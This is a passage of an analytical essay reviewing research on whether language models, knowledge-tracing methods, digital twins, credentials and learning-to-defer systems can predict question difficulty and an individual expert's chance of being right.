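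Role-play has worked better in some other experiments. Wang and colleagues describe one in which GPT-3.5 played students at five levels, and its accuracy generally rose with the level on all three sets of questions. However, each model the experimenters tried needed its own prompt.

Roles also improved the difficulty ratings in Li and colleagues' study, although not by imitating students. A single role could make the ratings better or worse, with no clear pattern, but averaging a model's ratings across all the role settings raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35. GPT-5's correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.47, and GPT-4.1's from 0.44 to 0.51. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise canceling out. If four ratings have independent errors of the same size, their average has half the error of each one, so averaging four repeats of the plain prompt might help about as much.

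The improvement was much smaller on the medical questions, where GPT-5 went from 0.36 to 0.39 and the average model from 0.13 to 0.16. Random noise was probably not the main problem there.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't show the models examples of real students' errors or train them on students' answers. Their results therefore apply to models given only a simple instruction, which is how most people would use them.

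### Simulated classrooms

Acquaye and colleagues had more success with role-play by simulating a whole class. They used 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a representative sample of American students in grades 4, 8 and 12. For each question, the government publishes the share of students who answered correctly.

Acquaye and colleagues simulated a class of 300 students at NAEP's four skill levels: 75 below basic, 105 basic, 75 proficient and 45 advanced. For each student, they prompted the model with the grade and skill level, and it answered the question in that role. If 180 of the 300 answers were correct, the predicted success rate was 60%. They then compared the predicted rates with the real ones.

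Single models reached correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.8. Combining the three best, all from Google's Gemma family, gave 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12. Asking the models directly what percentage of students would succeed gave correlations between −0.14 and 0.14. NAEP questions are public and may have been in the training data, but these low correlations suggest that the models had not simply memorized the success rates.

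The role-play also worked better here, with estimated ability rising from each skill level to the next. One likely reason is that the prompts drew on NAEP's descriptions of what students at each level can do, whereas Li and colleagues gave almost no description. Chen and colleagues point out that detailed prompts may dictate the errors. The simulation would then partly reflect what the prompt writer believes about weak students.

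Acquaye and colleagues also report that models with weaker mathematics made better simulated students, as the curse of knowledge would predict. Their figures are less tidy than that:

| Model | Questions it solved itself | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 72% | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3-8b | 81% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
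| Qwen3-4b | 93% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Gemma-2-9b was the weakest of these four at mathematics and predicted best in two of the three grades. But the two Qwen models were the strongest at mathematics and still predicted clearly better than Llama-3-8b. Gemma-3-27b solved 83% of the questions, about as many as Llama-3-8b, and its correlations were above 0.70 in every grade. Gemma-3-4b, the weakest of all ten models, solved 56% and was not among the three best predictors. A model's family seems to matter at least as much as its weakness in mathematics.

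Small details of the prompt also mattered. In a simulated class of 50, giving the students varied first names raised the correlation for grade 4 from 0.62 to 0.72. Random ID codes raised it to 0.66, and giving every student the same name made almost no difference. Acquaye and colleagues don't know why names help. Names may activate stereotypes about who is good at mathematics, or just make the prompts, and therefore the answers, more varied.

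The simulated students were also poor at making the same mistakes as real ones. Depending on the model, the most popular wrong answer in the simulated class matched the most popular wrong answer among real students on about 31% to 47% of questions. Acquaye and colleagues put chance at 25% for questions with four options, but only three of those options are wrong, so picking a wrong one at random would match a third of the time. Some of the models therefore did no better than guessing, which suggests that a simulated class can predict how many students will fail without reproducing why they fail.

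GPT-4o's direct estimates had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.15 on the NAEP questions, but the model reached 0.55 on SAT mathematics in Li and colleagues' study. The studies used different questions, and one asked for a percentage of students while the other asked for a difficulty rating. Either result alone would therefore be misleading about how well GPT-4o can rate mathematics problems.

### Which questions separate strong people from weak ones

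Two questions can be equally hard for a group but differ in how much success depends on ability. Suppose half of a class is strong and half is weak. On one question, 90% of the strong students and 30% of the weak ones succeed. On another, 65% and 55% do. Both questions have a success rate of 60%, but knowing a student's ability helps far more in predicting whether they will get the first one right.

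Testing specialists call this property item discrimination. They commonly measure it as the correlation between getting the item right and total test score. Some test makers add a steepness term to the Rasch formula that plays the same role. Anyone estimating one person's chance of success needs to know the item's discrimination, because it determines how much that person's ability should change the estimate.

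Chen and colleagues gave their 42 models the Cambridge questions with the correct answers and asked them to predict each question's discrimination. They tried each model with no role and with each of three roles, for 168 combinations. Discrimination tends to be lower in the more advanced English exams, so they compared questions only with others at the same level. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual discrimination was 0.012. The highest was 0.172, which is probably an overestimate because it was selected from so many results.

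Examples did not help either. GPT-5.5 had a correlation of 0.103 without examples, an average of 0.038 with four questions of known discrimination, and 0.013 with eight. The examples taught the models what range of numbers to use but not which questions should get the higher ones. They showed questions and their statistics, not students' actual errors, so the results don't rule out the remedy that Li and colleagues left untried.

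Chen and colleagues got better results by treating the models as test-takers. They counted a question as discriminating if the models that did well on the other questions also tended to get it right. Across all 168 combinations of 42 models and four role settings, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.231 with real discrimination. Almost none of that correlation came from role-play. The 42 models without roles gave 0.210, while the four settings of a single model gave −0.006 on average.

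A weaker model therefore seems to be a better stand-in for a weaker person than a strong model pretending to be weak. Xiong and colleagues report that Park and colleagues had earlier applied this idea to estimating difficulty, using a range of models as a synthetic class for a university database course. The resulting estimates had a correlation of 0.348 with real students' results.

But this approach may be less useful in medicine. Even Llama 2 7B, one of the weakest models in Li and colleagues' study, got 71% of the licensing questions right. The approach also depends on weak models failing for the same reasons as weak test-takers. In Chen and colleagues' data, the wrong options that attracted models overlapped moderately with those that attracted people (a correlation of 0.315). The correlation was only 0.086 for whether an option attracted mainly weaker or stronger test-takers.

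### Easy arithmetic that adults get wrong

The curse of knowledge is clear in simple arithmetic. In a test of 32 basic problems, only 34% of 770 Indonesian undergraduates correctly divided 100 by ½. The answer is 200, and common wrong answers were 50 and 100. Four AI systems, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2, each rated the problem's difficulty five times on a scale from 1 to 100, and their average rating was 12.

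Only 38% of the students could estimate the sum of 12/13 and 7/8. Both fractions are close to 1, so the sum is close to 2. Many students chose 19, the sum of the numerators, or 21, the sum of the denominators. The systems gave this problem an average rating of 13.

These are among the worst cases. Over all 32 problems, the systems' ratings had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.70 with estimated difficulty. The large errors were mostly on the fraction problems. Children learn these short procedures early, so a difficulty rating based on the curriculum or the number of steps would be low. The difficulty comes from beliefs such as "division makes things smaller", which many people still hold as adults.

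Professionals may have similar blind spots, where a widespread false belief makes a simple question hard. A model that rates such a question as easy would misjudge people most when many of them make the same mistake.

### What newer models have and haven't fixed

In 2026, Xiong and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and both ranked medical licensing questions by difficulty somewhat better than GPT-5 had in Li and colleagues' study. The difference isn't a clean measure of progress, because the newer figures come from a different prompt and only 201 of the 667 questions. With so few questions, even Claude Opus 5's lead of 0.08 could be due to chance.

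Xiong and colleagues provide a safer comparison, since they gave the same questions and the same prompt to 12 models. Each model rated every question as a percentile of difficulty, and the real percentiles average about 50 on both the USMLE and PANCE. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | USMLE average rating | USMLE rho | PANCE average rating | PANCE rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
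| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 0.443 | 20 | 0.488 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 0.394 | 12 | 0.421 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39 | 0.385 | 30 | 0.453 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53 | 0.160 | 47 | 0.186 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 0.134 | 40 | 0.317 |
| MedGemma 27B | 49 | 0.102 | 44 | 0.212 |

The three stronger models ranked the questions much better than the three weaker ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that capability stops a model from estimating what people find difficult, at least on medical exams. Li and colleagues' own medical results had already suggested the same.

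Their finding that strong models rate questions as too easy has held up much better. GPT-5.6 Sol's average rating on PANCE was 12, and it placed no question above the 58th percentile. Weaker models came closer to the right average but were poor at identifying which questions were hard. Some of this bias may come from misunderstanding the scale, since half of the questions must be above the 50th percentile however able the examinees are. But the bias also appeared on the Brazilian school-leaving exam and in Li and colleagues' study, where the scales were different.

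Guidance drawn from questions of known difficulty can correct part of the bias. When Xiong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 guidance it had written from several hundred such questions, its average difficulty rating rose from 25 to 39 on USMLE and from 20 to 26 on PANCE. Its ratings agreed better with the real difficulty bands on both exams, but its ranking of the questions by difficulty did not improve.

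A hospital usually has no such set of questions for its physicians, so a strong model's difficulty ratings would probably make the physicians look more reliable than they are.

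## The case for using what is known about the person

If a liver specialist is more likely than other physicians to answer the Wilson disease question correctly, the reason must be something about the specialist. This is the basic argument for using information about the person, which could be a record of past answers, a detailed description, or credentials. Records of past answers have the best supporting evidence so far, but nearly all of it comes from students doing mathematics online.

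### Tracking what a student knows

Knowledge tracing means predicting a student's next answer from the sequence of their earlier answers. Learning platforms use it to decide what a student should practice next. An early method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, deals with one skill at a time, such as adding fractions, and assumes that a student either knows the skill or doesn't. Nobody can observe this directly, so the method keeps a probability that the student knows the skill and revises it after every answer. It needs four numbers:

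| Parameter | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial knowledge | Chance that the student knows the skill before the first question | 0.40 |
| Learning | Chance that a student who doesn't know the skill picks it up between one question and the next | 0.15 |
| Slip | Chance of a wrong answer from a student who knows the skill | 0.10 |
| Guess | Chance of a right answer from a student who doesn't | 0.20 |

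A student can answer correctly by knowing the skill and not slipping, or by not knowing it and guessing well:

P(correct) = P(knows) × (1 − slip) + (1 − P(knows)) × guess

With the example values, the chance of a right answer to the first question is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48.

Suppose the student answers correctly. Knowing the skill accounts for 0.36 of the 0.48 chance of a correct answer, so the probability that the student knows the skill rises from 0.40 to 0.36/0.48 = 0.75. The student may also have learned the skill while working on the question, which raises the probability to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.79. The same formula gives a 0.75 chance of getting the next question right. If the student answers incorrectly instead, the probability of knowing the skill falls to 0.08, then rises to 0.22 after the learning step, which gives a 0.35 chance of getting the next question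 right. A single answer therefore moves the prediction from 0.48 to either 0.75 or 0.35.

Platforms estimate the four numbers from many students' answers. In its basic form, the method assumes that students never forget a skill and that every question on a skill is equally hard, so it would give a student the same chance of correctly adding ½ and ¼ as of correctly adding 12/13 and 7/8.

For a physician, the learning number could be close to zero, since one more case rarely changes what an experienced doctor knows, and the rest of the arithmetic would still work. It is harder to meet the requirement that somebody has marked the earlier answers. The Rasch model gives a rough idea of how many marked answers are needed. An answer to an item that matches the person's ability adds 0.25 to the precision of the ability estimate, just as it does for the item's difficulty. Ten such answers leave a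 typical error of about 0.63, and fifty leave about 0.28. For a physician whose true chance is 0.73, estimates would typically fall between 0.59 and 0.84 after ten answers, and between 0.67 and 0.78 after fifty. These ranges assume that we know the item's difficulty exactly, which we usually don't.

### Neural networks for the same task

Newer methods replace the four numbers with a neural network. *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version of deep knowledge tracing, using data that covered 149 mathematics skills. The method codes a wrong answer as the skill's number and a right answer as that number plus 149, so a wrong answer on skill 12 is coded as 12 and a right answer as 161.

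The network takes in a student's codes in order. After each one, it updates 128 numbers that summarize the student's record so far and uses them to calculate a probability of success for every skill. The prediction for the next question is the probability for that question's skill. During training, the program compares each prediction with what the student did and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

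This network can use an answer on one skill to change its prediction for another, which basic Bayesian knowledge tracing can't do. But its input identifies only the skill the next question tests, not the question itself. Other versions also use question numbers. Attention-based versions also draw directly on the earlier answers most relevant to the next question, so they don't have to compress the whole history into one summary.

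### Language models given the same records

A language model can do this task without special design, because a prompt can list the student's earlier questions and results. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) defines a demanding form of the task. The history includes the text of each question, the student's actual response, the hints they used and the time. The model must predict either whether the next answer will be right or exactly what the student will write.

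*Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with specialized models on the simpler form of the task, predicting whether a student's answer would be right or wrong. Most of the researchers work at Eedi, an educational technology company. They trained the specialized models on 512,000 answers from 12,800 students and tested all the models on 64,000 answers from 1,600 other students. No model had to predict a student's first ten answers.

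| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Yearly cost for 100,000 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized model with question text | 72.8% | 0.674 | under $2 |
| SAKT (attention-based) | 72.7% | 0.669 | under $2 |
| DKT (deep knowledge tracing) | 71.8% | 0.650 | under $2 |
| Llama 1B, trained on the task | 71.0% | 0.592 | $11,991 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.5% | 0.527 | $1,230 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.6% | 0.533 | $24,741 |
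| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% | 0.579 | $2,322 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses many cases in a category or wrongly puts many other cases in it. The figures here average the F1 for right answers and the F1 for wrong answers. Students answered 66.5% of the test questions correctly, so a program that always predicted "right" would have an accuracy of 66.5% but an F1 of 0.40. GPT-4o mini had a much lower accuracy but a higher F1. Its predictions evidently contained some information about which answers would be wrong, though it also predicted that many right answers would be wrong.

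The specialized models' lead is clear, but the study tested only small or older language models, and the result may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. The study also doesn't show how much the student's record contributed. Measuring that requires a baseline that uses each question's difficulty but no information about the student. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say they included one and that it scored 66.5%. But always predicting "right" gives exactly the same score, and a baseline that really used each question's difficulty would probably have done better. The gain from 66.5% to 72.8% could therefore come from information about the student, the question, or both.

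Hooshyar and colleagues object more broadly to using language models for this, arguing that a language model keeps no explicit account of what a student has mastered and so can't give stable estimates across many skills as the student learns. They tested this on about 450,000 answers from 7,981 students who used ASSISTments, an American mathematics tutoring system, in the 2009–2010 school year. On students left out of the training data, deep knowledge tracing had an AUROC of 0.83. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, reached 0.69 without training on the task and 0.77 with it. Without that training, it correctly predicted only 20% of the wrong answers.

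The language model also did worse than deep knowledge tracing early in a student's history, when a platform has the least data on them. Deep knowledge tracing got 30% to 31% of these early predictions wrong, compared with 33% to 36% for the trained language model and 39% to 41% for the untrained one.

Hooshyar and colleagues then checked whether the estimate for a skill went up after a right answer and down after a wrong one. The untrained language model's estimate moved the wrong way 50% of the time, which is what chance would produce. Training reduced this to 45%. Hooshyar and colleagues describe deep knowledge tracing as stable and directionally correct, but its estimates moved the wrong way 41% of the time. That seems to me a poor result for a method they present as the reliable alternative.

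The prompts in the comparison also left out the text of the questions, which is the kind of information a language model uses best. They included a number for each quiz and the name of its skill. Hooshyar and colleagues mention other research in which GPT-4, when given descriptive text, predicted the next answer as well as neural knowledge tracing did.

### Training a language model on answer histories

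A month before that critique, Norris, Gal and Bulathwela (2025) reported in *Next Token Knowledge Tracing* much better results from a language model that was given the text of the questions. They used 1.9 million answers from 39,873 students to 1,657 multiple-choice mathematics questions on the Eedi platform. They turned each student's history into a text that gave every question, its options and the word "Correct" or "Incorrect". They trained small Llama models to predict only that word for the next question.

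Norris and colleagues' larger model, with 3 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.903 and an accuracy of 78.9% on students it had not seen. The best of four neural knowledge-tracing models had an AUROC of 0.732. The language model's AUROC fell to 0.846 when it was given the name of the concept instead of the question text, and to 0.771 when it was given only an identification number for each question.

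The trained model also did as well on new questions as on familiar ones. Its F1 was 0.843 both on familiar questions and on ten that Norris and colleagues had kept out of the training, while the older models' F1 fell from 0.777 on familiar questions to 0.732 on new ones. This would be useful for a platform that adds new questions every week, or for a hospital, where every case is new.

But there are reasons to wait for a replication. The average question had about 1,150 answers, which is enough for a model that identifies questions only by number to learn how hard each one is, so it's surprising that adding the text raised the AUROC by another 0.13. When Norris and colleagues added a numerical summary of the text to one of the older models, its AUROC did not improve, and in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' study the specialized model that used question text was only 0.1 percentage points more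 accurate than the best one without it. The older models also performed unusually poorly here. Deep knowledge tracing had an accuracy of 63.2%, barely more than the 62.3% of answers in the data that were correct.

So it is still unclear whether a language model is the best tool for interpreting a person's answer record. All these studies used students who had dozens of marked answers to similar questions, and few professionals have a comparable record. A hospital that kept such records could also train a model on its physicians' past decisions.

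### Detailed personal profiles

If there is no record of a person's marked answers, a model could work from a description of the person. The largest tests of this idea use digital twins, which are language models prompted to answer as one particular person. The twins mostly predict opinions, preferences and personality traits, and rarely whether the person will get something right, so these tests are only indirect evidence about reliability.

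Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built digital twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, economic preferences and thinking skills. They made each twin by putting all of the person's answers into the prompt for GPT-4.1. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people, asked the twins the same questions, and compared the two on 164 outcomes.

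The researchers measured accuracy by how close a twin's answer was to the person's answer. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. They also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that did too.

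| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full profile's lead over demographics was only 0.002, which could be due to chance. A model given no information about the person achieved 88% of the improvement over random answers. Most people give fairly ordinary answers to most questions, so a model that gives ordinary answers is usually close.

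The correlations are more favorable to the profile. They rise with each step up in information, so the extra answers helped the model tell people apart. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen without any gain in accuracy. In their example, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins that know only the demographics answer 3 for both, and twins with full profiles answer 3 and 5. Each twin is off by one point, but the second pair is in the right order. The right order would be enough for choosing which of two physicians to ask.

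Even so, 0.197 is a weak correlation. Changing the settings raised it to 0.232 at most, and newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro did no better.

The most relevant of the 19 studies are the few that included questions with right and wrong answers. The twins tended to answer these questions perfectly, while the people they represented made mistakes. Each profile included the person's results on 85 questions about cognitive ability, so the model had evidence of the person's limits but largely failed to use it.

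Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same problem with other models and the same set of people. In a classic experiment, people estimate the number of African countries after seeing a high or low number, which tends to pull their estimates toward it. Twins based on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases, regardless of the number shown. In a test of betting strategy, 30% of people chose the best strategy, while every model chose it. Capable models also give too many right answers when told to act as a generic weak student, and giving them a detailed profile of a real person doesn't seem to fix this.

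Across 17 tasks, Zhang and Ma's twins had accuracies of 67.8% to 72.0%. Correlations calculated across different people's answers to the same question were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations calculated across one person's answers to different questions were much higher, but they are weak evidence that a model captures what is particular to the individual. If nearly everyone rates honesty highly and littering poorly, a twin that does the same will match almost anybody.

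More information about a person doesn't always help. Zhang and Ma's twins predicted answers to personality questions nearly as well from only the most relevant facts as from the full profile, but did clearly worse from demographics alone. A short list of a physician's results on similar cases might be more useful than a long biography.

### Specific memories and general descriptions

*Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the form in which a model receives the information also matters. The study used interviews with 188 people about products and services. A language model predicted what each person said in the second half of the interview, and another model scored 1,768 predictions from 0 (a contradiction or an irrelevant reply) to 1 (the same content in the same detail).

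Giving the model the earlier part of the interview and some screening information raised the average score by 0.062 to 0.087. Qin and colleagues then had a model condense what the person had said into about 100 words, in two ways. A summary of specific facts and events scored 0.264, and a description of general traits scored 0.248. The full record scored higher than both. In a test on 500 other people, quoting some of the person's own sentences also worked better than a summary of the same length.

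These differences are small, and the scores are low. A score of 0.33 means that a prediction points in roughly the right direction but misses the main content. No human checked the scoring. Still, the results suggest that a model estimating a physician's reliability should see the physician's cases and outcomes, since a summary such as "careful and good with rare diseases" leaves out details that may matter.

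### Low error without knowing the person

A low average error can give the false impression that a model has captured what is particular to each person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) showed this using the Facebook posts of 125 people who had also taken personality tests. The researchers gave four older models, including GPT-4, a person's posts and had them fill in a 60-question personality test as that person. They then compared the resulting trait scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the person's real scores.

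Google's Gemma estimated openness to experience no more accurately with people's posts than without them. Its average error was 0.49 when it saw the posts and 0.47 when it filled in the test without them. GPT-4, which also saw the posts, was off by 0.50 on average. Scores drawn at random from the general population were off by 0.68, but because Gemma beat that without any posts, the models' lower error may not mean they learned anything from the posts.

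Random draws are also easy to beat. If scores follow a bell curve, guessing the average score for everybody produces an error about 29% lower than drawing guesses at random from the same curve. A model can therefore beat the random draws just by avoiding extreme guesses.

When Di Cursi and colleagues divided people by their real openness scores, GPT-4's average error was about 0.2 for the highest quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the lowest quarter. About half of the 125 people scored 4.25 or higher, so guessing high for everyone would produce much the same pattern.

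Reliability estimates could fail in the same way, so anyone testing them should report errors separately for unusually strong and unusually weak people.

### Credentials

Credentials are the easiest information to get, and people use them all the time, but their value as evidence varies widely. In the eardrum study, accuracy rose steadily with rank, from junior residents to professors. Credentials were much less informative in two other studies.

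Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked 73 people whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to several people, an unspecified person, or one specific person. Among the native English speakers he recruited online, the 41 self-described experts, who had listed "English language" among their skills, were right 68.5% of the time, and the other 25 were right 69.0% of the time.

Hartmann doubts this means that expertise is useless for the task. He thinks the recruitment site probably didn't make clear that "English language" meant linguistics. In that case, many of the self-described experts may have had no relevant training, and the comparison tests a label that people chose for themselves.

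He also recruited seven local students who had done well in linguistics classes, and they were right 80.8% of the time even though English was not their first language. With so few students, the difference from the online groups could be due to chance (p = 0.104). Two of them had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which may have helped. The best student scored 95.7%, about 15 percentage points above the group's average, so even a credential that predicts accuracy would leave a lot unknown about the individual.

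Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, recruited 25 researchers with strong credentials in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. These researchers had written an average of 18.6 papers, and 68% had published on the exact topic they were assigned. Each saw pairs of research ideas and predicted which idea had performed better in published experiments.

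Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs. Their majority vote was right for 22 of them, or 48.9%, where guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The pairs also seem to have been harder than usual, since a version of GPT-4.1 trained on earlier results got 64.4% of them right, compared with 77% of the full set.

Wen and colleagues also picked the most accurate researcher for each topic, and these five together got 60.0% right. This is no evidence that any of the experts could do the task, because Wen and colleagues picked the five using the same answers that produced the 60.0%. If five people guess independently on nine pairs, the average number per topic, the best of them will get about 69% right on average.

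Practice may explain the difference between these studies. A professor of ear medicine has looked at thousands of eardrums and often found out later what was wrong. Publishing papers gives a researcher much less practice in predicting which of two untested ideas will do better. If this is right, a credential is useful when the person earned it by doing the same task and learning the results. With so few studies, this explanation is only a reasonable guess.

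### When the group replaces the person

An estimate based on a credential uses the success rate of a reference class. That is sensible when little else is known, but the group's rate should count for less as evidence about the individual builds up. A standard way to combine the two is a weighted average:

estimate = (k × group rate + n × personal rate) / (k + n)

Here n is the number of marked answers from the person, and k is the weight given to the group's rate, measured in answers. k should be larger when the group's members are more alike in accuracy. If their true accuracies typically differ from the group's average by about 11 percentage points, k is around 20.

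Suppose a junior resident belongs to a group that is right 54% of the time. If the resident got 4 of 5 earlier photographs right, the estimate rises only to 59%, because five answers are weak evidence. If the resident got 40 of 50 right, it rises to 73%. An estimator that still gave 54% after those 50 answers would be treating the resident as a typical member of the group despite good evidence to the contrary. This is a form of stereotyping, and it can happen even when the group's rate is accurate.

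Peng and colleagues think that digital twins do something similar with demographics. On average, the answers of twins with full profiles differed by 0.132 of the scale from those of demographics-only twins, and by 0.252 from those of the real people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes.

I find this second observation less worrying than they do. When predictions correlate at only 0.2 with the truth, their squared errors are smallest if they vary about a fifth as much as the real answers. Twins meant to stand in for people in a survey should vary as much as people do, but an estimate of someone's reliability should stay close to the average when the evidence is weak. Failing to use good evidence, such as the cognitive results in the profiles, is more serious.

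A model's estimate may also start from a false belief about the group. Hooshyar and colleagues warn that language models can absorb gendered assumptions about who succeeds in mathematics, and cite research that found gender bias in the feedback models give to students. Zhang and Ma describe a less obvious problem, in which a model infers facts that nobody stated from one fact in the prompt. A model told that someone is 65 may answer as if the person were also retired, in poor health or on a low income. In the same way, "junior resident" might lead a model to assume an age or a level of confidence that doesn't fit the person.

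The people least like a model's picture of their group will suffer most from this. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, or moderate political views. Human researchers make similar assumptions. Hartmann recruited only women aged 20 to 27 because earlier research suggested that they would be the best at his task. He had no men or older women to compare them with, so his results can't show whether that was true.

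We can also use the weighted average to test a model for this problem. We give the model the same record of 50 marked answers twice, once with the title "junior resident" and once with "professor". The two groups' rates in the eardrum study differ by 24 percentage points, so with k at 20 the estimate should be about 7 points higher for the professor. If it is 20 points higher, the model is giving the title far too much weight.

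## The case for learning each expert's strengths from past decisions

The weighted average gives the junior resident, who got 40 of 50 answers right, the same 73% chance of being correct on every photograph, including the kinds they usually misread. Anyone who had the 50 photographs as well as the answers could make a better estimate by checking what the ten mistakes have in common.

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries to learn from an expert's past decisions which cases the expert tends to get right. For each new case, the system either answers itself or passes the case to the expert. This is the most direct formal treatment of person-specific reliability, because the choice depends on how likely that expert is to get that case right.

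### The decision rule

Let x be the case, such as an X-ray, y the true label, such as "fracture", and m the expert's answer. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the standard rule, which in words is:

pass x to the expert if P(m = y given x) ≥ the classifier's probability for its most likely label

The left side is the chance that this expert is right about this case, and the right side is the chance that the classifier is right. The rule picks whichever is more likely to be right on each case, so no other rule makes fewer errors on average, as long as both probabilities are correct. The expert can beat even the best possible classifier because the expert may know things that are not in x, for instance from examining the patient.

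Suppose two radiologists and a classifier have each answered 100 questions about X-rays, half about fractures and half about enlarged hearts:

| | Fractures | Enlarged hearts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 45 of 50 (90%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 75% |
| Radiologist B | 30 of 50 (60%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 75% |
| Classifier | 40 of 50 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 80% |

If every question goes to whoever has the highest overall accuracy, the classifier answers them all and accuracy is 80%. The deferral rule sends fracture questions to A and heart questions to B, which raises accuracy to 90%. If only A is on duty, the classifier answers the heart questions and accuracy is 85%. The classifier would also answer a fracture question if its confidence in the answer were 95%.

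### Training the classifier and the deferral decision together

One way to apply the rule is to train a classifier and then train a separate model to predict when the expert is right. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trained both together, using only samples of the expert's decisions. Joint training lets the classifier focus on the cases the expert gets wrong.

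Their network gives a score to every label and one more score to the option "defer". A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is then:

loss = −log(share of the true label) − log(share of "defer"), with the last term counting only if the expert was right

Suppose an X-ray shows a fracture, and the network gives 0.5 to "fracture", 0.2 to "no fracture" and 0.3 to "defer". If the expert was right about this X-ray, the loss is 0.693 + 1.204 = 1.897, and the network can reduce it by raising the share of "defer". If the expert was wrong, the loss is 0.693, and the network can reduce it only by raising the share of "fracture", which takes some away from "defer".

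Over many similar cases, each option's share becomes proportional to the probability that the option is right. If "fracture" has a probability of 0.8, "no fracture" has 0.2, and A is right 90% of the time, the three numbers add up to 1.9. The shares are then 0.42 for "fracture", 0.11 for "no fracture" and 0.47 for "defer", so the system defers to A. With B, who is right 60% of the time, the numbers add up to 1.6 and the shares are 0.50, 0.13 and 0.38, so the system gives its own answer. When both radiologists are available, the network needs a separate "defer" option and an extra term in the loss for each. The shares become 0.32 for "fracture", 0.08 for "no fracture", 0.36 for A and 0.24 for B, so the system defers to A.

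With a single expert, dividing the share of "defer" by the sum of the other shares gives the expert's chance of being right. For A, 0.474 / 0.526 is 0.90. But a real network's shares are only approximate. If the share of "defer" came out at 0.55, the same division would give 1.22, which can't be a probability, even though the system would still have deferred correctly. Mou and colleagues list poor calibration among the problems that later researchers have worked on.

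Mozannar and Sontag proved that their loss is consistent, meaning that minimizing it gives the best deferral rule. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) point out that this kind of guarantee assumes the network could represent any function. Real networks are more limited, and the earlier losses could then miss a rule that makes no errors, even when the network can represent it. Mao and colleagues propose losses that avoid this problem under mild assumptions. These proofs don't show whether a given expert has stable strengths, or how many decisions it would take to find them.

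### Estimates for an average doctor

Some early work on this problem used real doctors but did not distinguish between them. It concerned diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the back of the eye. Doctors grade photographs of the eye from 1 to 5, and a patient graded 3 or higher needs to see a specialist.

*Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to predict from a photograph whether doctors would disagree about it. The network reached an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.766 for the best alternative, which used the spread of an ordinary classifier's probabilities as the prediction.

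The classifier's uncertainty is a worse guide to disagreement between doctors because they may know more than the image shows. Suppose a group of patients have very similar photographs, but their medical histories lead every doctor to give the same half grade 1 and the other half grade 3. A classifier that uses only the photographs would be split evenly between the two grades, although the doctors never disagree. A network that learns directly from disagreement would correctly predict that the doctors agree.

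However, doctors can all make the same mistake and agree with each other, so disagreement is not the same as error. The network also had no information about which doctor gave which grade. Raghu and colleagues mention an earlier attempt, also from 2018, to model each labeller separately. To their surprise, its best version did not use image features, which suggests that letting a labeller's reliability vary from image to image helped little.

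A year later, *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) used predictions of this kind to divide images between doctors and an algorithm. In the test set, several doctors graded each image independently, and a group of doctors then discussed it and agreed on a final grade. The doctors' error rate for an image was the share of independent graders whose decision on whether to refer the patient differed from the group's.

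One small network predicted the doctors' error on each image, and another predicted the algorithm's. The algorithm classified the images where its expected advantage was biggest, and doctors read the rest. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the algorithm alone had about 4%. The best split of images between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%.

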